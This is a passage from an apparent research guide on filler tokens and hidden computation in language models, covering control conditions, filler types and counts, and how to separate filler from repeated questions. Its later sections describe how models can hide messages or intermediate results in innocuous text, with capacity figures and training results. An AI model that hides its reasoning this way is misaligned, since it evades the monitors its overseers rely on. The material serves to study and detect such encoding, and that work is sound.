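| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.2% → 92.2% | 78.7% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.2% → 95.1% | 82.5% → 82.7% |

Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. The largest models had little room to improve on ARC, but Qwen2.5 32B barely changed even on MMLU, where it had plenty, and that fits their suggestion. However, Gemma was the second smallest model and got worse on both tests. *Think before you speak* found the opposite pattern in models trained with special pause tokens. The model with a billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks and the one with 130 million improved on six, perhaps because a very small model can't use the extra positions.

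Formatting could explain much of SmolLM2's gain. The last option normally comes right before "Answer:", which may lead a weak model to give that option's letter extra probability. This bias lowers accuracy only when it overrides an answer the model would otherwise get right. If spaces weaken the bias, accuracy rises without any new computation. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the option letters, so the gain can't be due to whether the model writes a sentence instead of a letter.

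An experimenter can't tell from the overall scores whether this happened, but could check by counting how often the model picks each letter, shuffling the options, and moving the spaces in front of the question. If SmolLM2 still gained 10 points with the spaces there, it couldn't be using them to work on the question. Jang and colleagues compared only two filler positions, before and after the word "Answer:", on maths problems whose prompts already included worked solutions. The model did much worse with filler after the label, probably because it tended to continue the filler, so that comparison tests formatting rather than computation.

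They also tested OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. Early in training, adding 64 line breaks lowered its score on ARC. Late in training this drop disappeared, and the versions trained to follow instructions scored about a point higher with line breaks than without. The model may have learned to compute at those positions, but it could just as well have learned to handle odd formatting.

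Answer format can matter in large models too, since certain filler words made Qwen3.5-397B stop giving bare answers. Scoring the probability of the right answer after a fixed label keeps wordy replies from counting as wrong, but filler could still lower that probability by making the model less likely to give a bare number.

### The control conditions together

No single condition rules out every other explanation for a gain from filler. An experimenter can run most of the conditions below on a commercial model that accepts filler, but renumbering positions and changing activations require the model's weights. The baseline is the same prompt with no filler anywhere. The last column is based on the assumption that the whole gain comes from work the model does on the question at the filler positions.

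| Condition | Cause it tests | Expected result if the gain is real computation |
|---|---|---|
| Filler after the question, in examples and test | None: this is the gain to be explained | Above the baseline |
| Same filler before the question, in examples and test | Length, position number, extra tokens that draw attention | Close to the baseline |
| No filler, but "Answer:" numbered as if filler came before it | Distance from question to answer | Close to the baseline |
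| Filler in the examples only | Look of the examples, activation shift in the question | No higher than the baseline |
| Filler in the test question only | Dependence on examples that contain filler | Above the baseline, perhaps by less |
| Filler after the question, not mentioned in the instructions | Hint in the instructions | Same gain as with the hint |
| Filler after the question, in the user's message or in the reply | Place in the conversation | Similar gain in both |
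| No filler, activations changed directly | General activation shift | Much smaller gain than with filler |
| Filler after the question, scored by the probability of the right answer | Change in answer format | Gain remains |

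## Varying the kind and the number of filler tokens

A test with one filler at one length can miss a real gain, or make an effect specific to one text look like a general ability. When Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Qwen3-235B scored 69.2% on multiplication, compared with 69.6% without filler. But with a fixed list of random numbers as filler and the same number of solved examples, its score rose in all five pairs of runs in their appendix, by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

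Varying the filler also helps test explanations of its benefit. If the benefit comes from the extra positions, any harmless text of the same length should help about equally, and longer text should help more, up to a point.

### Seventeen fillers of equal length

Baherwani and colleagues used 17 fillers. Six consist of digits: counting, Fibonacci numbers, primes, squares, the digits of pi and random numbers. Eight consist of words or letters: number words, the alphabet, the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"), animals, fruits, colours, US states and the dummy text "lorem ipsum". Two repeat a single item, either the word "pause" or an ellipsis, and the last is a list of random strings such as "xQ7". Every filler, including the random ones, is the same for every question.

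To compare fillers fairly, an experimenter has to match their token counts, because a word or number can take one token, like "pause", or many, like a large Fibonacci number. The researchers did this with a binary search. To get 100 tokens of counting, for example, a program might start with the first 64 numbers, which take about 128 tokens, then try 32, which take about 64, and keep narrowing the range until it reaches about 50. It has to repeat the search for each model because tokenizers differ. The researchers counted tokens with Anthropic's token-counting service for Claude models and ran the tokenizer themselves for open-weights models.

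The numbers from 1 to 100 take about 200 tokens in all 13 models, so a count of symbols can understate the number of tokens by a factor of two. Brauer and colleagues count symbols, which affects some of their comparisons. In their prompts, a number such as 5 takes two tokens, while a dot with its space takes one, so 50 numbers provide about twice as many tokens as 50 dots. When Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler, it did better with 25 numbers than with 25 dots. The numbers may have helped more because of their content or because they took up about 50 tokens. A run with 50 dots would help distinguish between these explanations.

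Many tokenizers merge an unbroken row of dots or spaces into a few long tokens, so 64 dots could provide far fewer than 64 token positions. The safest course is to tokenize the finished prompt, count the tokens between the question and the answer label, and report that number.

### A reversal on Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues tested all 17 fillers on multiplication with Qwen3-235B, varying the number of solved examples. The fillers that hurt most with no examples helped most with five or ten, while those that had helped most ranked at the bottom. Random numbers and the digits of pi, for instance, went from harmful to helpful. Counting raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.8 points in five pairs of runs with no examples, but with ten examples it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in one comparison and 2.4 in another.

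The evidence for this reversal is weaker with ten examples than with none. Without examples, the differences between fillers are large, but with ten, most are only a percentage point or two, and some don't recur. In a separate pair of runs with ten examples, accuracy was 70.3% without filler and 69.8% with the digits of pi.

The digit fillers probably do harm because a string of digits between a multiplication problem and "Answer:" looks like part of the problem or its solution. Solved examples show the model that the digits are neither, which would explain why the harm disappears, but not why the same fillers then outperform the others. Baherwani and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends on the combination of the filler and the text before it.

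Training can also change which fillers improve accuracy. Before the researchers trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with reinforcement learning, "lorem ipsum" raised its accuracy by 3.5 points and the NATO alphabet raised it by 2.9. After training, the same fillers lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 1.7 points, and counting and ellipses helped most. So an experimenter can't assume that the best filler for one version of a model will work for the next.

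Fillers had a much more consistent effect on Claude Opus 4.5. With ten examples, none of the 17 fillers lowered its accuracy on multiplication or arithmetic, and almost all raised it. Random strings were an exception and helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Counting helped most. The choice of filler still affects the size of the measured gain. On arithmetic, "pause" raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.7 points, and counting to 100 raised it by 11.2. A researcher who tried only "pause" would have found a real gain but perhaps underestimated it by 40%.

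### The coefficient of variation

The ratio that Baherwani and colleagues use to measure how much the kind of filler matters is called the coefficient of variation (CV):

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{s}{|\bar U|}.$$

Here $\bar U$ is the mean uplift across the 17 fillers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the 17 uplifts. Qwen3-235B had these results on multiplication with 100 filler tokens:

| Solved examples | Mean uplift | Standard deviation | CV | Fillers that helped |
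|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 12 of 17 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 of 17 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 12 of 17 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 9 of 17 |

With two examples, the CV is 1.3/1.6 ≈ 0.8, so the fillers typically differ from one another by a little less than the average gain.

The CV is misleading when the mean is close to zero. As the number of examples rose from two to 20, the standard deviation fell slightly, from 1.3 to 1.0, so the kind of filler mattered no more than before. But the CV rose ninefold, because the mean fell almost to zero. The researchers therefore interpret the CV only when the mean is clearly different from zero. The CV for ten examples is doubtful by that standard too, because an error of half a point in the baseline would change the mean from 0.8 to 0.3 or 1.3, and the CV from 1.4 to about 4 or 0.9.

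Sampling noise also inflates the CV, because 17 equally good fillers would still get slightly different scores. The noise seems small here, since at another filler count the standard deviation was only 0.5 with both ten and 20 examples. Chance alone probably doesn't spread the scores much more than that, so the spread of 5.2 points without examples must come mostly from real differences between the fillers.

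It's clearer to publish the mean and the standard deviation separately, along with the number of fillers that helped.

### When the filler breaks the answer format

Filler affected Qwen3.5-397B far more. Given ten solved examples and no filler, it got 90.6% of multiplication problems right. Baherwani and colleagues then added about 100 tokens of each kind of filler.

| Filler | Change from 90.6% (points) |
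|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers, ellipses, digits of pi | +1.5, +1.4, +1.2 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Squares, primes | −9.8, −10.0 |
| Random numbers, alphabet | −16.0, −16.3 |
| "Pause" | −78.9 |
| Random strings, US states, number words, "lorem ipsum", colours | −89.1 to −90.4 |
| Animals, fruits, NATO alphabet | −90.6 |

When the filler was a list of animals, the model abandoned the short format and wrote long outputs. The list is very unlikely to have destroyed the model's ability to multiply, because interference with the calculation would be expected to produce wrong numbers, many of them close to the right one. When the researchers mixed animals into the Fibonacci numbers, a share of 25% was enough to produce outputs so long that the server timed out. A scoring program that accepts only a bare number marks all of these outputs as wrong, even if the model could have calculated the answer.

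The model scored zero without any examples, which supports this interpretation. Ten solved products can't teach a model to multiply, so the examples must have mainly taught it to reply with a number. The word lists seem to reverse that effect.

The CV does not show this collapse, because dividing by the absolute value of the mean removes both the scale and the sign of the change. The model loses nothing with some fillers and everything with others, yet its CV is only about 0.9, close to the value for Qwen3-235B with two examples. The mean change is −50 points and the standard deviation is about 43.

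The middle of the table is harder to interpret. Primes may have broken the format in a tenth of the outputs, or they may have made the multiplication less accurate. To find out, an experimenter can count how many replies to each filler are bare numbers. With access to token probabilities, the experimenter can also take each digit of the answer in turn, given the correct digits before it, and divide the probability of the correct digit by the total probability of all ten digits. This removes the effect of probability moving to words and shows whether the model still favours the right digit.

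The 1.5 points from Fibonacci numbers are within the noise, but even a reliable gain of that size would need the same check.

### Filler count as a dose

A gain that grows with the amount of filler is better evidence that filler helps than a single comparison between runs with and without it. Brauer and colleagues varied the amount and found that the gain grew smoothly, levelled off, and shrank again when the filler was very long. On questions that add a number to one recalled fact, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% without filler to about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters, and the three kinds followed similar curves. On the systems of equations, every length they tried gave a statistically significant gain.

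Brauer and colleagues also scrambled the numbers and the letters. Scrambling keeps the same symbols and so provides about as many positions, but accuracy levelled off about ten points lower, at roughly 62%. With 800 questions, that gap is about four standard errors even in an unpaired test. They conclude that the filler must not disrupt the model, but that its content otherwise matters little. Scrambled filler still beat the baseline by about eight points, which fits the idea that extra positions help and disorder removes part of the benefit.

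The order of the filler mattered for Qwen3-235B as well. On the task of counting variables in code, animals were a strong filler and Fibonacci numbers a weak one. Baherwani and colleagues combined 50 tokens of each in both orders. Animals followed by Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain from animals alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Both mixtures provide 100 positions with the same content, so the number of positions alone can't explain the difference.

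The decline at great lengths can be steep. Jang and colleagues doubled the number of spaces before "Answer:" step by step, from 16 to 8,192. Three of their models had these scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Spaces | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 77.9% | 82.7% |
| 512 | 67.5% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
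| 1,024 | 64.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| 2,048 | 32.5% | 78.2% | 45.9% |
| 4,096 | 27.5% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8,192 | 25.7% | 25.1% | 17.2% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so by the end the models do no better than guessing. Jang and colleagues attribute this to training data, in which such long repetitions are rare. The kind of filler also affects how much a model tolerates. More than 64 copies of the special token that software uses to pad short texts severely reduced accuracy in every model except Llama. For Llama, the software used the end-of-text token instead, and accuracy with 256 copies was still well above the baseline.

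More filler doesn't always help, even at moderate lengths. Baherwani and colleagues tested their 17 fillers at three counts on Qwen3-235B. The mean uplift was smallest at 100 tokens with 2, 10 or 20 examples, but largest at 100 tokens with no examples. A researcher who had tested only one count, or only one number of examples, could have drawn either conclusion about the effect of length.

Some of the best-known results test only one number of filler tokens. In Ryan Greenblatt's figures for three-hop questions, which chain three facts together, Gemini 3 Pro scores 18% with no filler and 34% with 300 counting tokens. The gain is large, but those two scores don't show whether 30 tokens would have worked as well or 1,000 would have worked better. However, Brauer and colleagues, who cite the figures, describe his results on commercial models in general as rising smoothly with filler length, like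 their own.

### Why a rising curve doesn't prove computation

Adding filler tokens also lengthens the prompt and moves the answer further from the question, so either change could produce a rising curve.

Attention changes with the count too, and in a way that could produce the same curve. Suppose that each filler token draws $\varepsilon$ times as much attention as the rest of the prompt put together. The share of attention that $k$ filler tokens draw is then

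$$w = \frac{k\varepsilon}{1 + k\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the share is 9% for 10 tokens, 50% for 100 and 83% for 500, so it rises quickly and then levels off. If drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt helped the model for some general reason, accuracy could rise and level off in the same way even if the model did not use the filler tokens to work on the question.

In DeepSeek V3 the share grew much more slowly. Brauer and colleagues found that at layer 40, 13% of the answer position's attention went to the dots when there were 10, and 18% when there were 100. By the formula, the share would have risen to 60%. Lost attention at that layer would therefore be a poor explanation for a large difference in accuracy between the two counts, though the answer position in one layer is only part of the model.

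Shi and colleagues put slashes before the question, so the model could not use those positions to process it, but performance still varied with the number and kind of tokens. A gain that depends on the number of filler tokens can therefore arise without computation on the question.

### Crossing count with placement

The remedy is to vary the count together with something that should matter only if the model is computing. The control with filler before the question is the obvious candidate, and it becomes more informative when the experimenter runs it at every count. These results are invented:

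| Filler tokens | Uplift, filler after the question | Uplift, filler before it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 300 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The third column rises steadily, so in this example length alone helps somewhat. The last column removes that effect, and there the benefit specific to filler after the question seems to peak at around 100 tokens, although the second column stays level from 100 to 300. An unlucky baseline run can't distort the last column, because subtracting one uplift from the other cancels the baseline and leaves the difference between the two accuracies with filler.

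If the curves for filler before and after the question rose together, they would show that the amount of filler matters, but not that the model uses it to work on the question. If only the curve for filler after the question rose, prompt length couldn't explain the rise, but distance from the question still could. Baherwani and colleagues report the control with filler before the question for one kind of filler at a single count, and Brauer and colleagues say only that it gave no gain. Both tests could have missed a small effect that grows with the amount of filler.

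### Crossing count with difficulty

Harder problems should need more filler, but only if they are harder in the right way. In the toy model where each position does one step per layer, a model with $L$ layers can certainly finish a problem of $W$ steps, with a longest chain of $c$ steps, if it has at least

$$p = \frac{W - c}{L - c}$$

positions, provided that $c$ is smaller than $L$. With 10 layers and a chain of 4 steps, a problem of 40 steps needs 6 positions, one of 76 steps needs 12 and one of 148 steps needs 24. Doubling the parallel work doubles the positions needed, so the curve should level off at a higher filler count. If the chain is longer than 10 steps, no amount of filler is enough.

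*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on what transformers can do without a chain of thought, also concludes that filler can replace written reasoning only on tasks that the model can do in parallel. An experimenter can test this with two sets of problems, one that gets wider (more steps that can be done in parallel) and one that gets deeper (more steps that must be done in sequence). The curves should shift towards higher filler counts as the problems get wider, while the gain from filler should fade as they get deeper, however much filler the model gets.

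Neither Baherwani's group nor Brauer's has varied the number of filler tokens and the difficulty of the task together in a large model. Three-hop questions would be a good place to start, because the experimenter can add hops to make the chain of steps longer, or ask for several separate facts at once to add parallel steps.

The size of the accuracy gain alone is poor evidence of hidden computation. Suppose that filler multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.65 on every problem, for a reason unrelated to computation. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 62% on medium problems, from 90% to 94% on easy ones and from 5% to 8% on hard ones. The gain is largest on medium problems because the same change in odds changes accuracy most near 50%. A change with difficulty in the number of filler tokens at which accuracy levels off is better evidence, since a general effect like this one would level off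 at the same number for every difficulty.

### Choosing the counts

The gain tends to rise quickly and then level off, so filler counts should grow by a roughly constant factor rather than in equal steps. Five runs with, for example, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens cover the early rise, the plateau and perhaps the start of the decline. With 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, an experimenter could miss the whole rise and see only a flat line. At each count, the solved examples need the same amount of filler as the test question.

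Five kinds of filler are probably enough for a first test: spaced dots, counting, scrambled counting, a repeated word and a list of words. Dots and counting are the most likely to help, scrambled counting tests the effect of order, and the last two may reveal problems with the answer format. Testing each kind at five token counts gives 25 conditions and one baseline, which the experimenter should run at least twice.

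A single test for a trend is better than testing each of the 25 conditions against the baseline and reporting the best, because the best of many results is partly luck. For each question and each kind of filler, the experimenter fits a line to the scores against the base-10 logarithm of the token count, then averages the slopes over all questions. The average slope is the gain in points per tenfold increase in filler, and its standard error comes from the spread of the slopes between questions. The experimenter should decide beforehand which counts to include, because a steep drop at 1,000 tokens could cancel out a real rise from 10 to 300.

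The experimenter should use these first runs only to choose one filler and one count, and should measure the size of the gain in a final test on new problems. A count from the middle of the plateau is a better choice than the one with the highest score. If 100 and 300 tokens score about the same, the difference is probably due to chance, and 100 tokens take less compute and are further from the decline. Before generating the problems for the final test, the experimenter writes down the exact filler text, its token count, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule.

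## Separating filler from repeated questions and encoded messages

A filler test only works if the inserted text contains nothing about the question. Two other kinds of text can also raise accuracy, and an experimenter could mistake the result for a filler effect. Problem repetition states the question again. Steganographic encoding hides part of the working in text that looks innocent. After the question about the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), each might look like this:

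| Inserted text | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Ten dots, as after every other question | Nothing about the question |
| Repetition | The same question again | The question, which the model has already read |
| Encoded message | 74 dots, because tungsten's number is 74 | An intermediate result |

Strictly speaking, the 74 dots add no information, because the question already determines tungsten's atomic number. They do make the number easier to use, because later positions can start from it instead of working it out from the name. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) therefore measures a hidden message by how much more usable information the intended reader gets from a text than an outside observer does. In one demonstration, the intended reader saw a model's reasoning in plain English, while the observer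 saw part of it in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The gap grew smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share in cipher rose from none to all. Fixed filler has a gap of 0, since neither reader can learn anything from it.

### What a second copy of the question adds

Each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model processes the start of a question without information from the end. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* includes a task that shows this, in which the model reads a list of 50 names and then the request "What's the 25th name?" When the prompt is repeated, the second list comes after the first request, so the model can pick out the 25th name when it gets there. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this task from 21% to 97%.

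The paper compared single and repeated prompts in 70 combinations of model and benchmark, using seven models available in early 2025. Repetition did significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. At the paper's threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. On multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, which would be expected if repetition helps by letting the model process the second copy with the whole prompt already in context. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition did better in only 5 of 28 comparisons and worse in one, probably because written reasoning often begins by restating the question.

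Access to the whole question doesn't explain all of the benefit of repetition. On the name task and a similar one, models often did much better with three copies of the question than with two, even though they can already read the whole question while processing the second copy. The third copy gives them more positions to compute at and lets them use the states from the second copy, which are better informed than those from the first. So repetition may help partly for the same reason filler does.

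In the paper's control, padding the prompt to the same length with periods brought no gain, which seems to contradict this. But the padded prompts also told the model to ignore the periods as irrelevant. The benchmarks may also have been poorly suited to testing whether filler helps. Brauer and colleagues later found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, one of the seven models, by 30 points on systems of equations.

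Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had already tested repetition on older models. They put "Read the question again:" before the second copy. OpenAI's davinci-003, answering without a chain of thought, improved from 31% to 42% on one set of arithmetic word problems and from 19% to 25% on a harder one. Accuracy was highest with two or three copies and fell with more, perhaps because the models continued the pattern by repeating the question themselves. On the harder set, ChatGPT scored 77.8% with one copy, 78.1% with two and 79.5% with two and the added phrase, differences small enough to be chance. Xu and colleagues note that ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning on some datasets without being asked, so not all of their results are for immediate answers.

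Repeating a question doesn't always help. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models reading comprehension tests with the question stated once, three times or five times, and found no significant difference. They repeated only the question, after the passage, so the model never got a second reading of the passage. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could read the passage with the question in mind, but this did no better. Some of the tests left little room for improvement, since every model scored at least 88% on one dataset when it had the passage. With 500 questions per dataset, they could also have missed gains of a few points.

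### A repeated input used as filler

Pfau and colleagues designed a task, 2SUM-Transform, in which the model finds out how to decode the input only when it reaches the last token. The model has to count the pairs of inputs that add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. But the task encodes the inputs by adding a different amount to each digit. There are ten possible sets of amounts, and the last token identifies the one used.

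Suppose the true inputs are 12, 98 and 35. The first two add up to 00, so the answer is one pair. A disguise called P8 adds 31, 26 and 07 to the inputs, digit by digit, and the model reads "43 14 32 P8". No two of the disguised numbers add up to 00. When the model first reads 43, it can't decode it as 12 unless it works through all ten disguises at once. The inserted text then repeats the disguised inputs with a dot after each one, as "43 . 14 . 32 ." The model has now read P8, so it can recover the true numbers at these positions and compare them, even though they never appear in the text.

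| Text between the input and the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True inputs written out (chain of thought) | 95.1% |
| Disguised inputs repeated, with dots | 93.6% |
| None | 78.7% |
| (Always giving the most common answer) | 63% |

The repeated inputs recovered about 90% of the benefit of the chain of thought. This figure comes from the best of five training runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. As in the 3SUM experiment, the models were small and learned to use the inserted text partly from written-out solutions.

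Pfau and colleagues call the repeated inputs filler, because a model might restate a question in the same way before answering it. But the inserted text differs from question to question, so it is a repeat mixed with filler. The copies may help because each one starts with the number that the model has to convert. Plain dots might help as much, since they also come after P8 and the model can read every input from their positions. A run that replaces every token in the repeated text with a dot would show whether the copies matter.

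### Comparing repetition and filler at equal length

A second copy of the question adds token positions as well as content, so a fair comparison needs filler with the same number of tokens as that copy. If the questions vary in length, the filler can't be the same for all of them. It's easiest to use questions of equal length, such as products of two four-digit numbers on a model that writes each digit as one token.

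One condition combines filler with a repeat of the question. To keep all conditions the same length, the experimenter can make every insert twice as long as the question, so a 30-token question gets a 60-token insert. The experimenter then runs each condition twice, once with the request at the end ("*bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21. What is 2 × *cad* − 29?") and once with it at the start ("Find 2 × *cad* − 29, where ..."). The accuracies below are invented.

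| Text between question and answer | Request last | Request first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| Filler | 57% | 61% |
| A different question, twice | 55% | 59% |
| The same question, twice | 66% | 63% |
| Filler, then the same question | 67% | 64% |

In this example, filler adds 7 points when the request comes last and 6 when it comes first. Repeating the question beats filler by 9 points when the request comes last but by only 2 when it comes first. So the content of the repeat helps mainly when the model first read the definitions without knowing what it had to find. Replacing one of the two copies with filler doesn't lower the score, which suggests that the replaced copy provided only extra positions.

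The position of the request affects the benefit of filler too, because the model can attend to the whole question from filler tokens placed after it. When the request comes last, a model that can't start work without it may gain more from both dots and a repeat. It is therefore useful to measure how much repetition's advantage over filler shrinks when the request comes first. Some advantage may remain even then, because in "What is 4821 times 7396?", for example, the model still reads the first number before it knows the second.

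Adding a different question after the real one controls for the form of the text. A repeat reads as a question and a row of dots does not, which could itself affect how the model answers. If the added question is chosen at random, it contains no information about the real one. The main danger is that the model will answer the wrong question, so the instructions in every condition should say that only the first question counts, and the solved examples should follow the same format. The experimenter can also count how many of the model's wrong answers would be correct for the other question.

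Baherwani and colleagues didn't test repeated questions, though they report that Ryan Greenblatt found a benefit from them in recent frontier models. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison, mostly with models that read images as well as text. In its one text-only test, repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score by 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and by 0.7 points when it could reason first.

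They also combined filler with repetition by putting a blank white image between two copies of the question. Compared with two copies alone, the blank image raised average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5, 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. An equal length of spaces helped much less. The models could write out their reasoning, so the gains may not carry over to tests where they must answer immediately.

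In another test, Zhang and colleagues let models attend only to the inserted text and the label "Answer:" when choosing an answer, though the inserted positions had been able to attend to the original image and question. Compared with the label alone, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 38.8 points higher with a copy of the question, 40.9 higher with spaces and 31.7 higher with dots, but did not improve with "lorem ipsum". Spaces can therefore hold as much of the information the model needs as a second copy of the question, at least in this model. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well with spaces as with a copy, but did not improve with dots.

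The order of the parts made little difference in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image either before the question, where its tokens can't attend to the question, or after it, where they can. Compared with a single image, the average gain was 0.4 points when the repeat came before the question and 0.5 points when it came after.

### How many bits filler can carry

Text can encode a message about a question only if the text varies from question to question. A text that can take $N$ forms carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Filler that the experimenter fixes in advance has only one form, so the text carries $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits about the question, although the model's internal states at the filler tokens may still hold information about it.

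When the model writes its own filler, it might choose one of the 17 fillers that Baherwani and colleagues used, or choose to stop after anywhere from 1 to 100 tokens.

| What the model can choose | Possible texts | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of 17 fillers | 17 | 4.1 bits |
| A length from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Both | 1,700 | 10.7 bits |
| A dot or a comma at each of 100 positions | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

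Different answers need very different amounts of information:

| Answer | Possible answers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | At most 235 | At most 7.9 bits |
| Product of two four-digit numbers | At most 40.5 million | At most 25.3 bits |

A model choosing among 17 fillers could easily encode the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it couldn't encode a whole product, even if it also chose the filler's length. However, it may only need to encode one hard intermediate step. A length from 1 to 100 is enough to encode tungsten's atomic number or any two digits of a product.

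These figures are upper limits, which a model reaches only if it uses all the texts equally often. If it counts 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 16 fillers, the limit falls from 4.1 bits to about 0.9. Even that variation may be random and unrelated to the question. The experimenter can check whether the choice of filler or its length predicts the answer better than it does after shuffling the texts among the questions.

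It's safer to allow only one filler text. Brauer and colleagues did this by scoring only the outputs in which Kimi K2.5 wrote exactly the right filler. This prevents the model from encoding a message in the filler, but discarding the other outputs may introduce a selection effect.

### Swapping text between questions

If the model's filler does vary, a text-swap test can show whether the variation affects its answers. The model first writes filler for many questions. The experimenter then pastes the filler written for one question after a different question and has the model answer. In the comparison condition, the experimenter pastes each question's own filler back after it, so the model continues from supplied text in both cases. The model recomputes its internal states each time, so only the text carries over from one question to the other.

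Suppose the model writes 74 dots when asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The experimenter pastes those dots after the same question about gold and carbon, where the right answer is 79 + 6 = 85. If the model answers 80, which is 74 + 6, it has probably used the number of dots as the first atomic number. One such error could be a coincidence, but the same pattern over many pairs of questions would be strong evidence of an encoded message.

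| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own and swapped filler help equally | The answer doesn't depend on a message in the text. Extra positions or another general effect could explain the gain. |
| Own filler helps more than swapped filler | The text suits its question. It may contain a message, or simply have a better length for that question. |
| Swapped filler moves answers towards those of the other question | The text contains a message that the model uses. |
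| Neither helps | There is no gain to explain. |

The second result is the hardest to interpret because a model may write more filler for harder questions, and the extra length may help without encoding any result. The experimenter can check this by swapping filler only between questions of similar difficulty whose fillers have the same length. If the advantage of a question's own filler disappears, length was probably the reason, though it could have either carried a message or simply provided more positions. Pairs with different answers are best because they show whether the swap moves the answer in a particular direction.

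Shuffling and rewording help locate an encoded message. Shuffling a list of animals removes anything encoded in their order, but not in the list's length or in the choice of animals over fruits. Replacing the animals with other words removes a message encoded in the word choice, and cutting every list to the same length removes one encoded in the length. Rewording ordinary sentences keeps their visible meaning but changes details such as the first letter of each sentence.

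Accuracy can drop after such a change even when the filler contains no message. Scrambling the counting filler lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about ten points, although that filler was the same for every question. The experimenter should therefore make the same change to fixed filler and check whether accuracy drops less than it did with the model's own filler.

Researchers have used rewording mostly on ordinary written reasoning. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) cites two such studies. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues paraphrased between 20% and 100% of a large model's reasoning and found no sign of a hidden code. In 2025, Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and also found no sign of one. Karpov calls both weak evidence. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of questions, then removed or replaced its reasoning about the first question. They found no sign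 that this reasoning carried hidden information about the second.

A text-swap test can't say anything about fixed filler, because the swapped texts are identical. That case requires swapping the model's internal states instead.

### How well models can encode results

Encoding a known number in a text is much easier than using the text to calculate. Karpov tested 34 models on encoding. Each model answered an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while the first letters of its sentences spelled out a series of digits according to a key. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 54% of the four-digit series completely right but none of the 16-digit ones.

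When the series consisted of eight single-digit numbers, Opus 4.5 got all of them right. The numbers always go up in equal steps, so only three such series exist: 0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9. Choosing one of them conveys only 1.6 bits, whereas eight freely chosen digits would convey 26.6 bits, enough for a product of two four-digit numbers. The result shows that the model can choose suitable first letters, but not that it can send 26.6 bits. Other studies that Karpov summarises report hidden messages of about 4.6 bits from models with suitable prompts, and up to 32 bits when the sender and receiver had agreed on a code.

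Karpov then tested whether five models could solve a problem through hidden text, using problems that a model solved with visible reasoning but failed when it answered directly. For comparison, the model wrote 400 periods before answering. None of the five models did better with hidden text than with periods. GPT-5.4 solved 9 problems only with hidden text and 18 only with periods, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 3 only with hidden text and 35 only with periods.

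The comparison favours filler, because an answer with hidden text counted only if another model noticed no open reasoning in it. One of the filler results is also suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with periods, apparently out of 150, after failing all 128 when answering directly. There were 50 problems of each of three kinds, so at least 78 of the 128 must have come from the two kinds that were also used in a second experiment. In that experiment, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems with periods alone. It may have written out its reasoning in the first experiment, as it did in 90% of its outputs when Baherwani and colleagues had it count before answering.

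*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares how easily models learn to hide given values in text and to calculate through hidden text. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B learned to hide given values in the formatting of an answer within about 100 steps. When it also had to calculate the values, it got only 69% of them right after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Training directly on correct examples worked better, but models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn to calculate through hidden text as to learn to hide given values, and some never learned it.

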